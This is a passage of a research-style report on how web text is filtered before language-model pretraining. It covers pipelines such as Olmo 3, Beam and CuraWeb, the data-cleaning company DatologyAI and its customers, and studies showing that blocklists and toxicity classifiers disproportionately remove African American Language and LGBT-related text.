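# Centralized data-cleaning services as a source of values in AI models

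## How web text is cleaned before a model is trained on it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It learns to do this from trillions of words of existing text, most of which come from the public web. Before training, developers run the collected pages through a series of programs that discard most of them, and some developers then have another language model rewrite part of what remains. Many developers build these programs themselves. Others get the programs or the finished dataset from a data-cleaning service, a provider that supplies filters, classifiers, rewriting tools or cleaned datasets to more than one developer. If the provider's tools classify a kind of text as toxic, badly written or redundant, that text drops out of every customer's training data.

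Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the larger, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the cleaned text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people, using example answers, ratings or rewards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code for its Olmo models along with the models themselves. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train, with roughly 47 spent on pretraining and two short follow-on stages, and nine on post-training. This section covers the cleaning done before pretraining.

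### Why developers throw text away

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation has been collecting since 2008. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that the unfiltered archive leans towards English and towards wikis, news sites and blogs, and that a small, active minority of people, disproportionately from rich Western countries, writes most of the web. In the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*, Held, who worked on training data at Meta, shows students a random sample of the archive and calls most of it "garbage (or worse)". Much of any crawl is spam, pornography, navigation menus, cookie notices and product descriptions repeated across many sites.

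A developer who skipped filtering would get a worse model for the same money, because the developer pays for computing on every token whether or not the model learns anything useful from it. The choice of filter also has a large effect on the model's performance. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) held the training recipe fixed and varied only the data. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of one filtering model.

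The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives the most recent detailed figures on how much text is discarded, based on the company's in-house pipeline. Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and outside suppliers, and removing exact copies left 97 billion distinct documents. It set aside pages about mathematics, code and science for separate treatment. The remaining English text came to 100.8 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies cut that to 47.0 trillion, hand-written rules cut it to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. Together, these three steps removed about 93% of that English text.

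### One page through the pipeline

Several of the steps use a classifier, a small model that gives each document a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to be English. The developer must then pick a threshold, the score that separates documents to keep from documents to remove. A filter is any rule or classifier used to decide whether a document is kept or removed.

Suppose a supporter of a small football club writes a blog post about a lost match. It runs to six hundred words, in the dialect of the town, with two swear words. (The post is invented. The steps are the ones developers report.)

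The crawler has stored the post as HTML, the code from which a browser draws a page, with the menu and adverts mixed in. *Text extraction* pulls the plain text of the post out of this HTML. In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues extracted the text themselves instead of using Common Crawl's ready-made version, which raised their main benchmark score by at least 2.5 points.

In *language detection*, a program guesses which language the plain text is in and gives a confidence score. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the Chinese company Meituan, includes only documents that score above 0.5 for English. The post could already be removed at this step, because detectors are less reliable on minority dialects.

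*Rule-based checks* keep or drop a document based on its text and web address. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages from a list of spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, were repetitive or contained stock spam phrases. An ordinary blog post should pass these checks. Together with the English filter, they reduced the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

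*Toxicity filtering* scores each document on how rude, hateful or otherwise harmful readers are likely to find it, and removes those that score too high. The two swear words now count against the post. Developers differ a lot at this step. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a dedicated classifier for sensitive content, while *DataComp-LM* left toxicity filtering to future work. Some developers disclose very little. The data-filtering passage in Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions removing "certain personal information and other sensitive data" but gives no method or amount.

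*Quality scoring* rates how closely a text resembles examples that the developer chose as good, called the reference text. In *DataComp-LM*, the reference text combined model-written answers to instructions with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and the filter kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. A match report in dialect does not look much like either kind of reference text. The threshold was deliberately strict, because keeping the top 15% or 20% lowered the benchmark score from 41.0 to 39.8 and 38.7, respectively.

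*Deduplication* removes copies across the whole collection. If the club's newsletter reprinted the post, it removes one of the two. Copies are very common. In Olmo 3, exact copies made up 67% of the documents that had passed the rules. Removing these, along with near-copies and repeated passages, cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

*Rewriting*, which not every developer does, uses a language model to turn the remaining documents into new text. Reflection used it in a stage just after Beam's main pretraining run to turn technical passages into tutorials and discussions with "a clearer, more consistent presentation". Rewriting the football post in the same way would probably remove its dialect.

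The last step, *mixing*, combines the cleaned web text with code, academic papers and other sources in chosen proportions to produce the training set. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mix. Beam's mix has much less web text, with 35% in English and 5% in all other languages together. Code makes up slightly more than 35%, and science and mathematics make up 24%. Mixing can also repeat documents. Reflection's schedule included its best-rated English pages about twice, so one page that survives cleaning may still count half as much as another.

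The order of these steps varies. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual order as quality filtering, deduplication, then toxicity filtering, whereas Reflection removes duplicates first and scores quality last. The steps themselves vary less. *FLUX* (2026), which proposes its own pipeline, calls the core design of existing ones "largely homogeneous".

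The pipelines' developers also choose filters, thresholds and mixing proportions in similar ways, mostly by training small models on the candidates and comparing the results. Ettinger and colleagues chose their proportions by scoring small models on a set of benchmark tasks. Reflection accepted a change to its recipe if the change reliably reduced the computing needed to predict held-out text and did no harm elsewhere. In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues found human judgments of quality to be of limited use for finding good training data. In this field, "quality" therefore roughly means whatever raises the scores. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests did not cover fairness, safety or languages other than English, so a filter could do badly on all of these and still be chosen.

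### How a filter can affect values

In this report, a model's values are the consistent patterns in what it treats as acceptable, normal, important or true in its outputs. A model doesn't need to believe or want anything to have values in this sense. It only needs to do something like consistently mark down job applications written in one dialect, or consistently present one side of a policy dispute as common sense.

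Filtering can change whose writing the model learns from. Ziems and colleagues write that a filter using Wikipedia as its standard of good text mainly preserves Standard American English in the third person, in a neutral and fairly formal register. They also cite earlier work in which quality filters that used Wikipedia and similar pages as reference text favoured writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Because rural teenagers do not write like an encyclopedia, such filters can exclude their writing even if nobody intends it.

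Filtering can also change which topics remain, sometimes by accident. Reflection tested a widely copied set of rules on the technical web pages it had chosen to keep, and found that the rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in mathematics, code and science. *CuraWeb* describes a similar fault in a rule that drops pages with too few alphabetic characters. The rule is meant to remove garbled text, but it also removes pages full of equations. Both teams noticed because they were looking for technical material and had benchmarks on which it improves scores. Topics without a benchmark don't have this protection. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters and of the guardrails that screen finished models, found that both flag text mentioning transgender people, women and Central Americans for removal more often than comparable text. Reviewers would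 have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged.

The text that survives filtering can also influence which opinions and styles a model treats as normal. A model trained on ten thousand articles for a policy and one thousand against it may treat support as the default. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) measured the political leaning of documents in the training data of three model families and compared it with the models' stances on eight policy issues. The skew in the documents correlated strongly with the stance of most base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. This correlation doesn't establish that the documents caused the stances, or that filtering caused the skew. Attributing the skew to a filter would also require showing that it was smaller before filtering.

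In practice these effects overlap. If a filter drops the football post and others like it, the training data loses a group of writers and some coverage of small clubs, and the model learns from the rest that match reports are written in standard English.

### Measuring what a filter keeps

The retention rate of a filter is the share of documents that it keeps. *CuraWeb* reports this rate for almost every step. Removing exact copies, for example, reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, a retention rate of 22.4%. The choice of thresholds alone can greatly change the rate. The team's relaxed rules kept 87.3% of the documents that reached them, while the conventional versions of the same rules would have kept 32.6%.

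A low retention rate is not evidence of bias, since most of the web is junk. The more telling number is the retention ratio, which is one group's retention rate divided by that of a comparison group:

retention ratio = (share of group A kept) ÷ (share of group B kept)

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. If a filter keeps 40% of blog posts in a dialect and 50% of otherwise similar posts in standard English, the ratio is 0.8. That may look tolerable, but a pipeline has several filters in a row, and the ratios multiply. Here is the same filter pattern three times over, with invented numbers:

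| | Standard English posts | Dialect posts | Dialect posts as a fraction of their fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| After the first filter | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| After the second | 250 | 160 | 0.64 |
| After the third | 125 | 64 | 0.51 |

The last figure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. Although each filter is only mildly uneven, the three together leave about half as much text in the dialect as equal treatment would have.

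The multiplication is valid only if each ratio is measured on the documents that reach that filter. Ratios measured separately on raw text can be badly misleading. For example, if the three filters were identical, each might have a ratio of 0.8 when tested alone on raw text. Run in sequence, the second and third would remove nothing, because the first would already have removed everything they would drop. The overall ratio would be 0.8, but multiplying the three ratios would give 0.51. Real filters are somewhere between identical and unrelated, so to measure their combined effect, an auditor has to follow the same documents through the whole pipeline.

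The comparison group matters just as much. *CuraWeb*'s quality filter removed pages about adult content, online communities and games at well above the average rate, but rarely removed pages about religion or clothing. *CuraWeb* reports that the usual reason was broken formatting, such as garbled text or sentence fragments. If games pages really are messier, even a fair filter would keep a smaller share of them than of all other pages, giving a ratio below 1. Comparing games pages with equally tidy pages on other subjects would be more informative.

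Li and colleagues argue in *CuraWeb* that when every step relies on the same idea of quality, the bias can "compound across the entire pipeline". Their figures suggest that it need not, at least for topics. They used entropy to measure how evenly documents were spread over 26 broad subjects, where equal shares would score 4.7 bits. Raw Common Crawl scored 4.44. Their pipeline, which was designed to preserve the spread of topics, largely did so, and the final dataset scored 4.30 after rules, classifiers, deduplication and sampling. FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset that selects pages only for educational value, had a less even spread, scoring 3.73. However, entropy over subjects does not measure the loss of a dialect. A filter could drop every match report written like the football post, keep the same number in standard English, and leave the score unchanged.

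## Who cleans training data for more than one developer

Reflection built its own pipeline for Beam, so a badly chosen threshold in it affects Beam and whatever people build on it. If ten companies relied on one supplier to clean their data, the same mistake would spread much further. How far would depend on whether the supplier gave them finished documents, a score for each document, or software to run on their own documents.

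### What customers of the same provider have in common

Developers who train on the same ready-cleaned dataset share its documents and gaps. They can filter the dataset further or mix it with other sources, but they have to go back to Common Crawl or another raw collection to recover a missing page.

A *classifier or scoring service* supplies only a number for each document. Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, is an online service, while the quality classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and *DataComp-LM* are files that anyone can download. Developers who score the same pages with the same classifier get the same ranking, though each picks its own threshold. If one keeps the top 10% and another keeps the top 20%, every page in the first developer's data is also in the second's, and neither has any of the bottom 80%.

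A *commercial curator* sells most or all of the cleaning process. Its customers share classifiers, rewriting instructions and default settings, even when they have no documents in common.

| What the provider supplies | What its users share | What each user can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A ready-cleaned dataset | The documents, and everything its makers left out | Further filtering, mixing and repetition |
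| A classifier or scoring service | The ranking of documents | The pages to score, and the threshold |
| A curator's software | The methods and default settings | The source data, the intended uses, and any settings the provider leaves open |

### DatologyAI and its customers

The main commercial example is DatologyAI, a company in San Mateo, California. It was only starting to work with customers in November 2024. In December 2026 it announced raising $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion (HedgeCo Insights, 2026, *DatologyAI Raises $100 Million Series B at a $1 Billion Valuation*). The company said its revenue had grown tenfold in a year, to "mid-eight figures".

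Reuters, whose parent company Thomson Reuters is a DatologyAI customer, reported in December 2026 that DatologyAI's revenue was just under $3 million at the start of the year. Ten times that is just under $30 million, which is a little low for "mid-eight figures", so the two reports may cover slightly different things. DatologyAI was a very small business until 2026, and it probably had little influence on most of the models released before then.

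DatologyAI has named a few customers, and the amount of training data it handles for them varies widely. It prepared all the pretraining data for Arcee AI, which builds open models. Thomson Reuters used it for mid-training, a shorter stage after the main pretraining run, on a private collection of legal text. According to DatologyAI's *Inside the data refinery*, that stage used 100 billion tokens, after 15 trillion in pretraining, so DatologyAI handled less than 1% of the text. The company still reports a 5% gain on legal benchmarks, but whoever cleaned the 15 trillion tokens had far more text to make decisions about. The trading firm Hudson River Trading is both a customer and an investor, and what it trains with the software is not public.

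DatologyAI's product, Curation Studio, runs inside the customer's own cloud account and the customer's staff operate it, so DatologyAI doesn't need to see the customer's documents. The software handles rule-based checks, quality scoring, deduplication, rewriting, mixing and detection of leaked test questions. DatologyAI says that nothing leaves the customer's environment.

This arrangement protects trade secrets, but it also affects who can notice a bad filter. In *Technical Deep-Dive* (2024), DatologyAI says that privacy concerns may keep it from looking at customers' data, which makes manual filtering harder, and gives this as one reason to let models do the filtering. In such cases nobody at DatologyAI reads the pages its classifiers reject, though the customer's staff could.

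How much two customers share also depends on how many settings they change. DatologyAI lets customers supply examples of the tasks they care about, and its software then emphasises similar text. But the company's *We believe every company should own its intelligence* also advertises "presets and automation" for teams "from beginners to experts", and beginners seem likely to leave most presets unchanged.

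A customer who supplies examples may still leave in place the defaults that affect values. A trading firm, for example, would supply financial documents and get more financial text. It would have no reason to supply football reports in dialect, so the default classifier would probably keep treating dialect the same way.

### The data behind Arcee's models

Arcee used to fine-tune other companies' models, and released its first model trained from scratch in July 2025. It had roughly ten people and had to choose between building a cleaning pipeline and hiring a company that already had one, according to a DatologyAI case study. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, called it "a relief" to concentrate on infrastructure, customization and post-training while a partner improved the data.

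DatologyAI prepared 8 trillion tokens for the first model, AFM-4.5B. It prepared 10 trillion for Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, which Arcee released in December 2025, and 20 trillion for the much bigger Trinity Large. More than 8 trillion of Trinity Large's tokens were synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote them, often by rephrasing existing text.

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) give more detail in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, which lists the DatologyAI team among its authors. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens. The synthetic part was about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. DatologyAI rephrased the web text by building on methods from *BeyondWeb*, by its researchers Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025). For example, it turned some pages into questions and answers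 and gave others a more instructional tone. DatologyAI therefore decided which pages to keep and, through its rewriting, also set the style of over 40% of the mix.

DatologyAI's decisions also carried over from one model to the next. The 10-trillion-token dataset for Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini reused the AFM-4.5B dataset and added mathematics and code. If DatologyAI's filters wrongly removed a page from the AFM-4.5B data in 2025, that page would also be missing from the data for the two Trinity models, unless the later additions restored it. Trinity Large used a separate mix.

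Some of the decisions determine whose writing is included. The Trinity Large mix targets 14 languages besides English, including Vietnamese and Bengali but not Turkish or Swahili. The report's data section doesn't specify whether Arcee or DatologyAI chose them. If the list is a DatologyAI default, it could affect the models of every customer that accepts it, rather than only Arcee's.

Sirovatka and colleagues argue that businesses often need clarity about where a model's data came from. Their data section gives token counts, languages and broad subject areas, but no thresholds, retention rates, or criteria for toxicity, dialect or viewpoint. A business that downloads Trinity Large can learn who cleaned the data, but can't learn from that section which kinds of text they removed.

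Trinity Large is widely used. DatologyAI reports that the model's reasoning version processed 3.37 trillion tokens in its first two months on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to many companies' models.

Arcee is good evidence that a developer will hand nearly all its pretraining data decisions to a supplier. It's much weaker evidence of centralization, which requires at least two developers whose data went through the same filters with similar settings. Thomson Reuters is the natural comparison, but its legal collection is private, so outsiders can't check whether DatologyAI's software treated both companies' text the same way.

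### What DatologyAI has tested

The 2024 *Technical Deep-Dive* reports DatologyAI's tests of its text pipeline. The company started with RedPajama, an open dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens, and removed exact copies, which left 774 billion. It then ran its pipeline on portions of this data and trained small models on the output. Its best 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.5% across 15 benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for the same model trained on the deduplicated RedPajama and 56.1% when trained on the dataset from *DataComp-LM*. Training on DatologyAI's data also matched the RedPajama model's accuracy with about an eighth of the computing. These gains give a ten-person company with a fixed budget a strong reason to buy DatologyAI's service.

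All 15 benchmarks measure whether a model correctly answers questions on subjects such as school science, reading comprehension and common sense. Social IQA, which covers people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, is probably the closest to a test of values, but its answers are also scored as right or wrong. None of the benchmarks measures whether a model produces toxic text, handles different dialects equally well or favours one side of a political dispute.

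The benchmarks also influenced what the pipeline kept. DatologyAI trained its filtering models on reference text that it knew was similar to the evaluation tasks, and it found that the choice of reference text strongly affected the results. Another of its methods repeats documents that resemble a chosen target. The company acknowledged that this can raise benchmark scores while making the model worse in practice, so it limited the repetition and checked for leaked test questions. These precautions address inflated scores, but they wouldn't reveal a filter that removed one group's writing at twice the usual rate if the scores stayed high.

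The Arcee case study and three DatologyAI product pages (the two quoted above and *While others clean, we curate*) also don't mention tests for toxicity, dialect or viewpoint. Sales pages advertise performance, so an omission there is weak evidence that the company doesn't run such tests. The list of benchmarks in the technical post is better evidence, but it dates from 2024. DatologyAI may run these tests privately or for customers who ask.

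### Public datasets and free tools

The RedPajama experiment also shows how a public dataset can pass its filters on to a commercial cleaner. RedPajama's makers wanted to imitate the training data of Meta's Llama model. About 87% of their tokens came from Common Crawl. They filtered most of these pages themselves, partly with a classifier that selects pages resembling Wikipedia. They took the rest of the pages from C4, a 2020 dataset whose makers had already applied several hand-written rules and a filter for unsafe content.

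Most of DatologyAI's own hand-written rules then had little effect, which the company attributed to the earlier cleaning. If both routes had dropped the football post, DatologyAI could not have recovered it. The company chose RedPajama partly because its target customers also tend to start with data that someone has already cleaned to some extent. A customer who starts with a public dataset gets data shaped first by the judgments of whoever made it and then by DatologyAI's.

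Filters also spread when one dataset's makers copy another's rules. DatologyAI notes that FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token open dataset, uses many of C4's rules, and that *DataComp-LM* took its rules from an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb that leaves out 92% of it. A page that broke one of the rules FineWeb copied from C4 would be missing from all three datasets, even though they look independently filtered.

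Developers can also use old datasets to build a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Arcee did this for Trinity with non-English text from C4. This is a minor use, because a tokenizer affects how efficiently a model handles a language but doesn't teach it facts or opinions. Still, someone who checked only the source of Trinity's pretraining data would miss this use of C4.

It is harder to establish how many finished models were trained on these public datasets. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), which analyses harmful content in web data, names Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb as datasets that developers use for pretraining. A reliable count would require developers to disclose their sources, and many disclose little. Anyone can download an open dataset without telling its makers, so many more developers could be using these datasets than have said so in print.

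The FineWeb-Edu and *DataComp-LM* classifiers are just as hard to track, and it matters whether a developer has reused the classifier itself or only the method. DatologyAI describes its model-based filtering as similar to that of Li and colleagues, but it trained its own filtering models. Two classifiers built the same way from different reference text can rank pages quite differently. A developer who downloads the original classifier gets its ranking, including any bias against dialect.

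NVIDIA's NeMo Curator, a free toolkit for cleaning data at scale, leaves still more to the user. DatologyAI lists it among the open tools that offer a workable starting point, but says such tools are often rigid and take a lot of expertise to customize. Two developers who use NeMo Curator with different filters may share little more than the code that runs them, but if both keep the same ready-made configuration, they also share most of the judgments built into it. A list of NeMo Curator's users wouldn't show which configuration each one runs, so it would be a poor measure of centralization even if complete.

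### Laboratories that clean their own data

The biggest developers seem to do most of their data cleaning themselves, which is the strongest evidence against a highly centralized picture. DatologyAI wrote in 2024 that advanced cleaning was mostly restricted to companies that could afford large in-house data teams, and it counted 69 people on the data-related teams credited in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Leavitt, one of the company's founders, repeated the point in *Automated Curation of Foundation-Scale Pretraining Datasets*. DatologyAI wants to sell everyone else what the large laboratories already have, so this is a sales argument, but the company is also conceding that the developers with the most widely used models had managed without a service like its own.

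Reflection and Meituan both built their own data-cleaning pipelines, and Anthropic has tested an in-house filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes using a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretraining models from scratch on the remaining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, while useful abilities survived. The experiment doesn't show how Anthropic cleans the data for its commercial models, but it does show that the company can design a filter for its own purposes and measure the effect without a supplier.

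An in-house team can also catch faults in borrowed rules, as Reflection did with rules that would have removed most of its technical text. A ten-person company that buys cleaned data is less likely to notice such faults, because it may have neither the raw pages nor the staff to compare them with the cleaned version.

Even laboratories that buy data don't necessarily use it as delivered. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (roughly "AI data companies on the rampage", 2026), a Chinese trade report, says that suppliers of post-training data find experts and produce training tasks, while the model companies keep their own quality checks. Some laboratories run experiments to see what a purchase contributed, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. A laboratory that buys 100,000 examples may rework them into 300,000.

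A vice-president of Mercor, an American data supplier, told reporters that suppliers make some datasets with one laboratory for its exclusive use and can sell others to several. Mercor works mostly in post-training, where examples are expensive and buyers can inspect a fair number of them. Nobody can read trillions of tokens of web text that way, so buyers may not check pretraining data as closely.

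A laboratory that cleans its own data depends less on any one company, but its filters may still resemble everyone else's. Developers read the same papers, copy the same rules and choose filters by similar benchmarks, so two laboratories that had never bought cleaning services could still remove much the same text. A rule change at DatologyAI wouldn't fix that, because each laboratory would have to change its own pipeline.

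### The customers DatologyAI cannot name

According to the December 2026 Reuters report, DatologyAI also works for two very large technology companies that its contracts forbid it to name. Their size doesn't show how much of their data DatologyAI handles, so they could matter more than all the named customers together, or hardly at all. If one of them uses DatologyAI as Arcee did, for all the pretraining data of a major model, a single company's filters may already affect the answers that a great many people read. If the work resembles the Thomson Reuters project, DatologyAI may have handled less than 1% of the text for one specialised model.

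DatologyAI's backers include M12, Microsoft's venture fund, and Amazon's Alexa Fund. These investments don't show that Microsoft or Amazon is a DatologyAI customer, because venture funds invest in many companies whose products their parent companies never use.

To tell whether two DatologyAI customers share judgments about text, an outsider would need to know not only their names but also which classifiers each ran, at which thresholds, and which presets each changed. DatologyAI itself may not have all of this information, because its software runs in the customer's cloud and the customer's staff choose the settings. Any removed documents that were kept would also be in the customer's cloud.

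For now, secrecy about customers makes a shared fault hard to trace. Suppose researchers found that models from two large companies were both unusually bad at the same dialect. The companies might have bought the same cleaning software, started with the same public dataset, or copied the same rule from a paper. If a contract hid the supplier's name, the researchers couldn't tell which had happened or which other models to check.

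## What blocklists and toxicity classifiers remove

Outsiders can't run DatologyAI's filters, but they can download several older ones that developers have used for years, run them on web pages and count what the filters remove. The studies in this section tested open tools like these, not commercial services. Some are blocklists, which remove documents that contain listed words. Others are toxicity classifiers, which score each text for rudeness, hate and other harm.

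### One listed word removes a whole page

The best-studied blocklist is the one used to build C4, the 2020 web dataset that supplied part of RedPajama. C4 started as the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its filters dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. The blocklist also removed every page that contained even one banned word, regardless of the word's meaning in context or the page's length. If either swear word in the football post were on the list, the filter would remove the entire six-hundred-word post.

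The stock-photo company Shutterstock wrote the list to keep rude words out of its search suggestions. Its notes to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) call the contents "subjective" and give the test for inclusion as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" This test is sensible for a search box, where a wrongly listed word does little harm because a user who wants pictures for a sex-education leaflet can still type the word in full. C4 excludes any page that contains a listed word, so the same mistake would remove the leaflet itself from the dataset.

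*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made with every filter except the blocklist. That version had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, while C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist therefore removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. Removed pages averaged around 1,400 tokens, compared with around 430 for the pages that remained.

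When a single match is enough to remove a page, longer pages are more likely to be removed. If one sentence in a hundred contained a listed word, at random, a ten-sentence page would have about a 10% chance of removal and a hundred-sentence page about a 63% chance. Real swear words cluster on certain pages, so the true numbers will differ, but long pages are still removed more often.

The blocklist also affected how T5, a model trained on C4, splits words. Its tokenizer was built from the cleaned text, in which the word "sex" never appears, so it splits that word into "s" and "ex".

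### Whose pages the C4 list removed

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the removed pages and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the others were hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

They then estimated which variety of English each page was written in. The varieties included African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety that many African Americans use, which some studies call African American English. The last column of the table applies the retention ratio to their figures, with White-aligned English as the comparison group.

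| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages the blocklist removed | Share of pages in the final C4 | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% | 0.72 |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% | 1 |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% | 0.99 |

A ratio of 0.62 from a single filter is very low, but the blocklist is not the main reason that C4 contains so little AAL. Based on these figures, AAL made up only about 0.11% of pages even before the blocklist ran. The rest of the shortage must come from elsewhere, such as the makeup of the web, the earlier filters, or a dialect detector that fails to recognise AAL on web pages.

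The detector is a weak point in this evidence. Its makers built it from 60 million tweets by linking the words people used to the census makeup of the places they tweeted from, but Dodge and colleagues applied it to web pages. The measurement may also be partly circular. The blocklist includes a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. A page containing that word is more likely to be classed as AAL and is always removed, so the method could account for some of the 42%. Those pages were still removed, but a typical AAL page without such words may have been less likely to be removed than the figure suggests.

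Of the 22 kinds of identity mention that Dodge and colleagues ranked, words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual" were most strongly associated with removal, ahead of racial and ethnic terms. They don't give a removal rate for pages mentioning sexual orientation. They read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Among those mentioning "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, and among those mentioning "gay", 36% were. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. In this small sample, the blocklist mostly removed roughly the kind of text it was meant to remove, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives. Dodge and colleagues recommended that dataset makers stop using blocklists on web text.

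### From ratings to a score

A toxicity classifier should do better than a blocklist because it takes more than one word into account. Developers build one in four steps:

1. They collect a large number of online comments.
2. They pay people to label each comment, for example as toxic or not toxic.
3. They train a model to predict the labels from the text.
4. They run the model on web pages and remove whatever scores above a threshold.

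Wang and colleagues give the common definition of toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. This is a natural standard for moderating a comment section, but it fits a novel, a court transcript or a medical page less well because these aren't discussions.

*Dolma* (2024), which documents an open three-trillion-token dataset, shows how the last two steps work. Its makers trained two small classifiers on a public set of rated comments, one to detect hate and one to detect sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" text. They then split web pages into sentences, scored each one and deleted those above the threshold. The same process would probably have removed a sentence or two from the football post and kept the score, the goals and the complaints about the referee.

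The makers tried two thresholds on the classifiers' 0-to-1 scale. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the content, while 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%, including sentences that the classifiers rated as almost certainly harmless. The stricter threshold generally gave better benchmark results, but the makers chose 0.4 because they needed enough tokens to reach their target size. They plan to use stricter thresholds for future versions, which will start with more raw text. Neither the benchmark results nor the token target measured how much harm the deleted sentences would have done.

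Changing the threshold can't make a mediocre classifier accurate. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) tested the models in Google's Perspective API on 16,000 Reddit comments that people had already rated, trying every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Only one model, for severe toxicity, reached 75% precision, and it needed a threshold of 0.9. At that setting, a quarter of the comments it flagged were not toxic according to the raters. Raising a threshold also lets more toxic text through.

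### What the raters knew

A classifier can only learn its raters' standard, so it matters who the raters were and what the developers told them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by paid online workers. In both, tweets that appeared to be in African American Language were more likely to carry a toxic label, with a correlation of 0.42 for "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 for "abusive" in the other. Removing every tweet that contained a given word barely changed most of the correlations, so those correlations didn't depend on a single slur.

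Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% of AAL tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of White-aligned tweets. The second wrongly flagged 26.0% of AAL tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of White-aligned tweets.

A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this, because the first classifier was correct on 94.3% of AAL tweets and only 87.5% of White-aligned ones. The dataset's creators collected tweets by searching for terms from a hate-speech database, so most of the AAL tweets were labeled offensive, and a classifier that marked nearly every tweet as offensive would score well on them.

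Perspective had the same problem when Sap and colleagues tested it in December 2018. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAL, at 95%. Its raters had seen the text of each comment but no information about the writer.

To test how much this missing context matters, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of workers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, the second also saw an estimate of its dialect, and the third was told the likely race of its author. Among workers who saw only the text, 42.5% of ratings of AAL tweets said that the tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% with the dialect cue and 30.1% with the race cue. The share of ratings saying that the tweet offended the workers themselves fell less, from 26.9% to 23.2% with the dialect cue and 18.0% with the race cue. The dialect cue did not produce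 a statistically significant change in the average rating of the workers' own offence.

However, both sets of instructions suggested an answer by telling workers that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless when Black speakers use them. Some workers may have followed this hint, or may not have wanted to seem prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, so the experiment also can't show how AAL speakers would have rated the tweets. It does show that a few lines of instructions can lead to 22–29% fewer "yes" answers when workers are asked whether an AAL tweet could offend someone. A classifier trained on the labels would reproduce that difference for every developer who used it.

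*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also reports that toxicity classifiers were more likely to flag AAL tweets. In the same study, people rated text that a filtered model generated in response to tweets in the two dialects. The automatic toxicity scores were much higher for responses to AAL tweets, but people rated both sets of responses as similarly toxic.

These results are less independent than they look, because the dialect studies rely on the same detector or on tweets sorted with it. *How AI Fails* (2025), which built a tool for demonstrating dialect bias to the public, also drew its 20,000 sample tweets from that collection. Sap and colleagues ran one check without the detector, using tweets from people who had stated their own race. The bias remained, but the gap was smaller. The first classifier rated tweets by African American authors offensive about 1.5 times as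 often as tweets by white authors, compared with more than twice as often when the detector sorted the tweets. Many African Americans don't tweet in AAL, which would shrink the gap even if the detector were perfect.

### Which filters developers use

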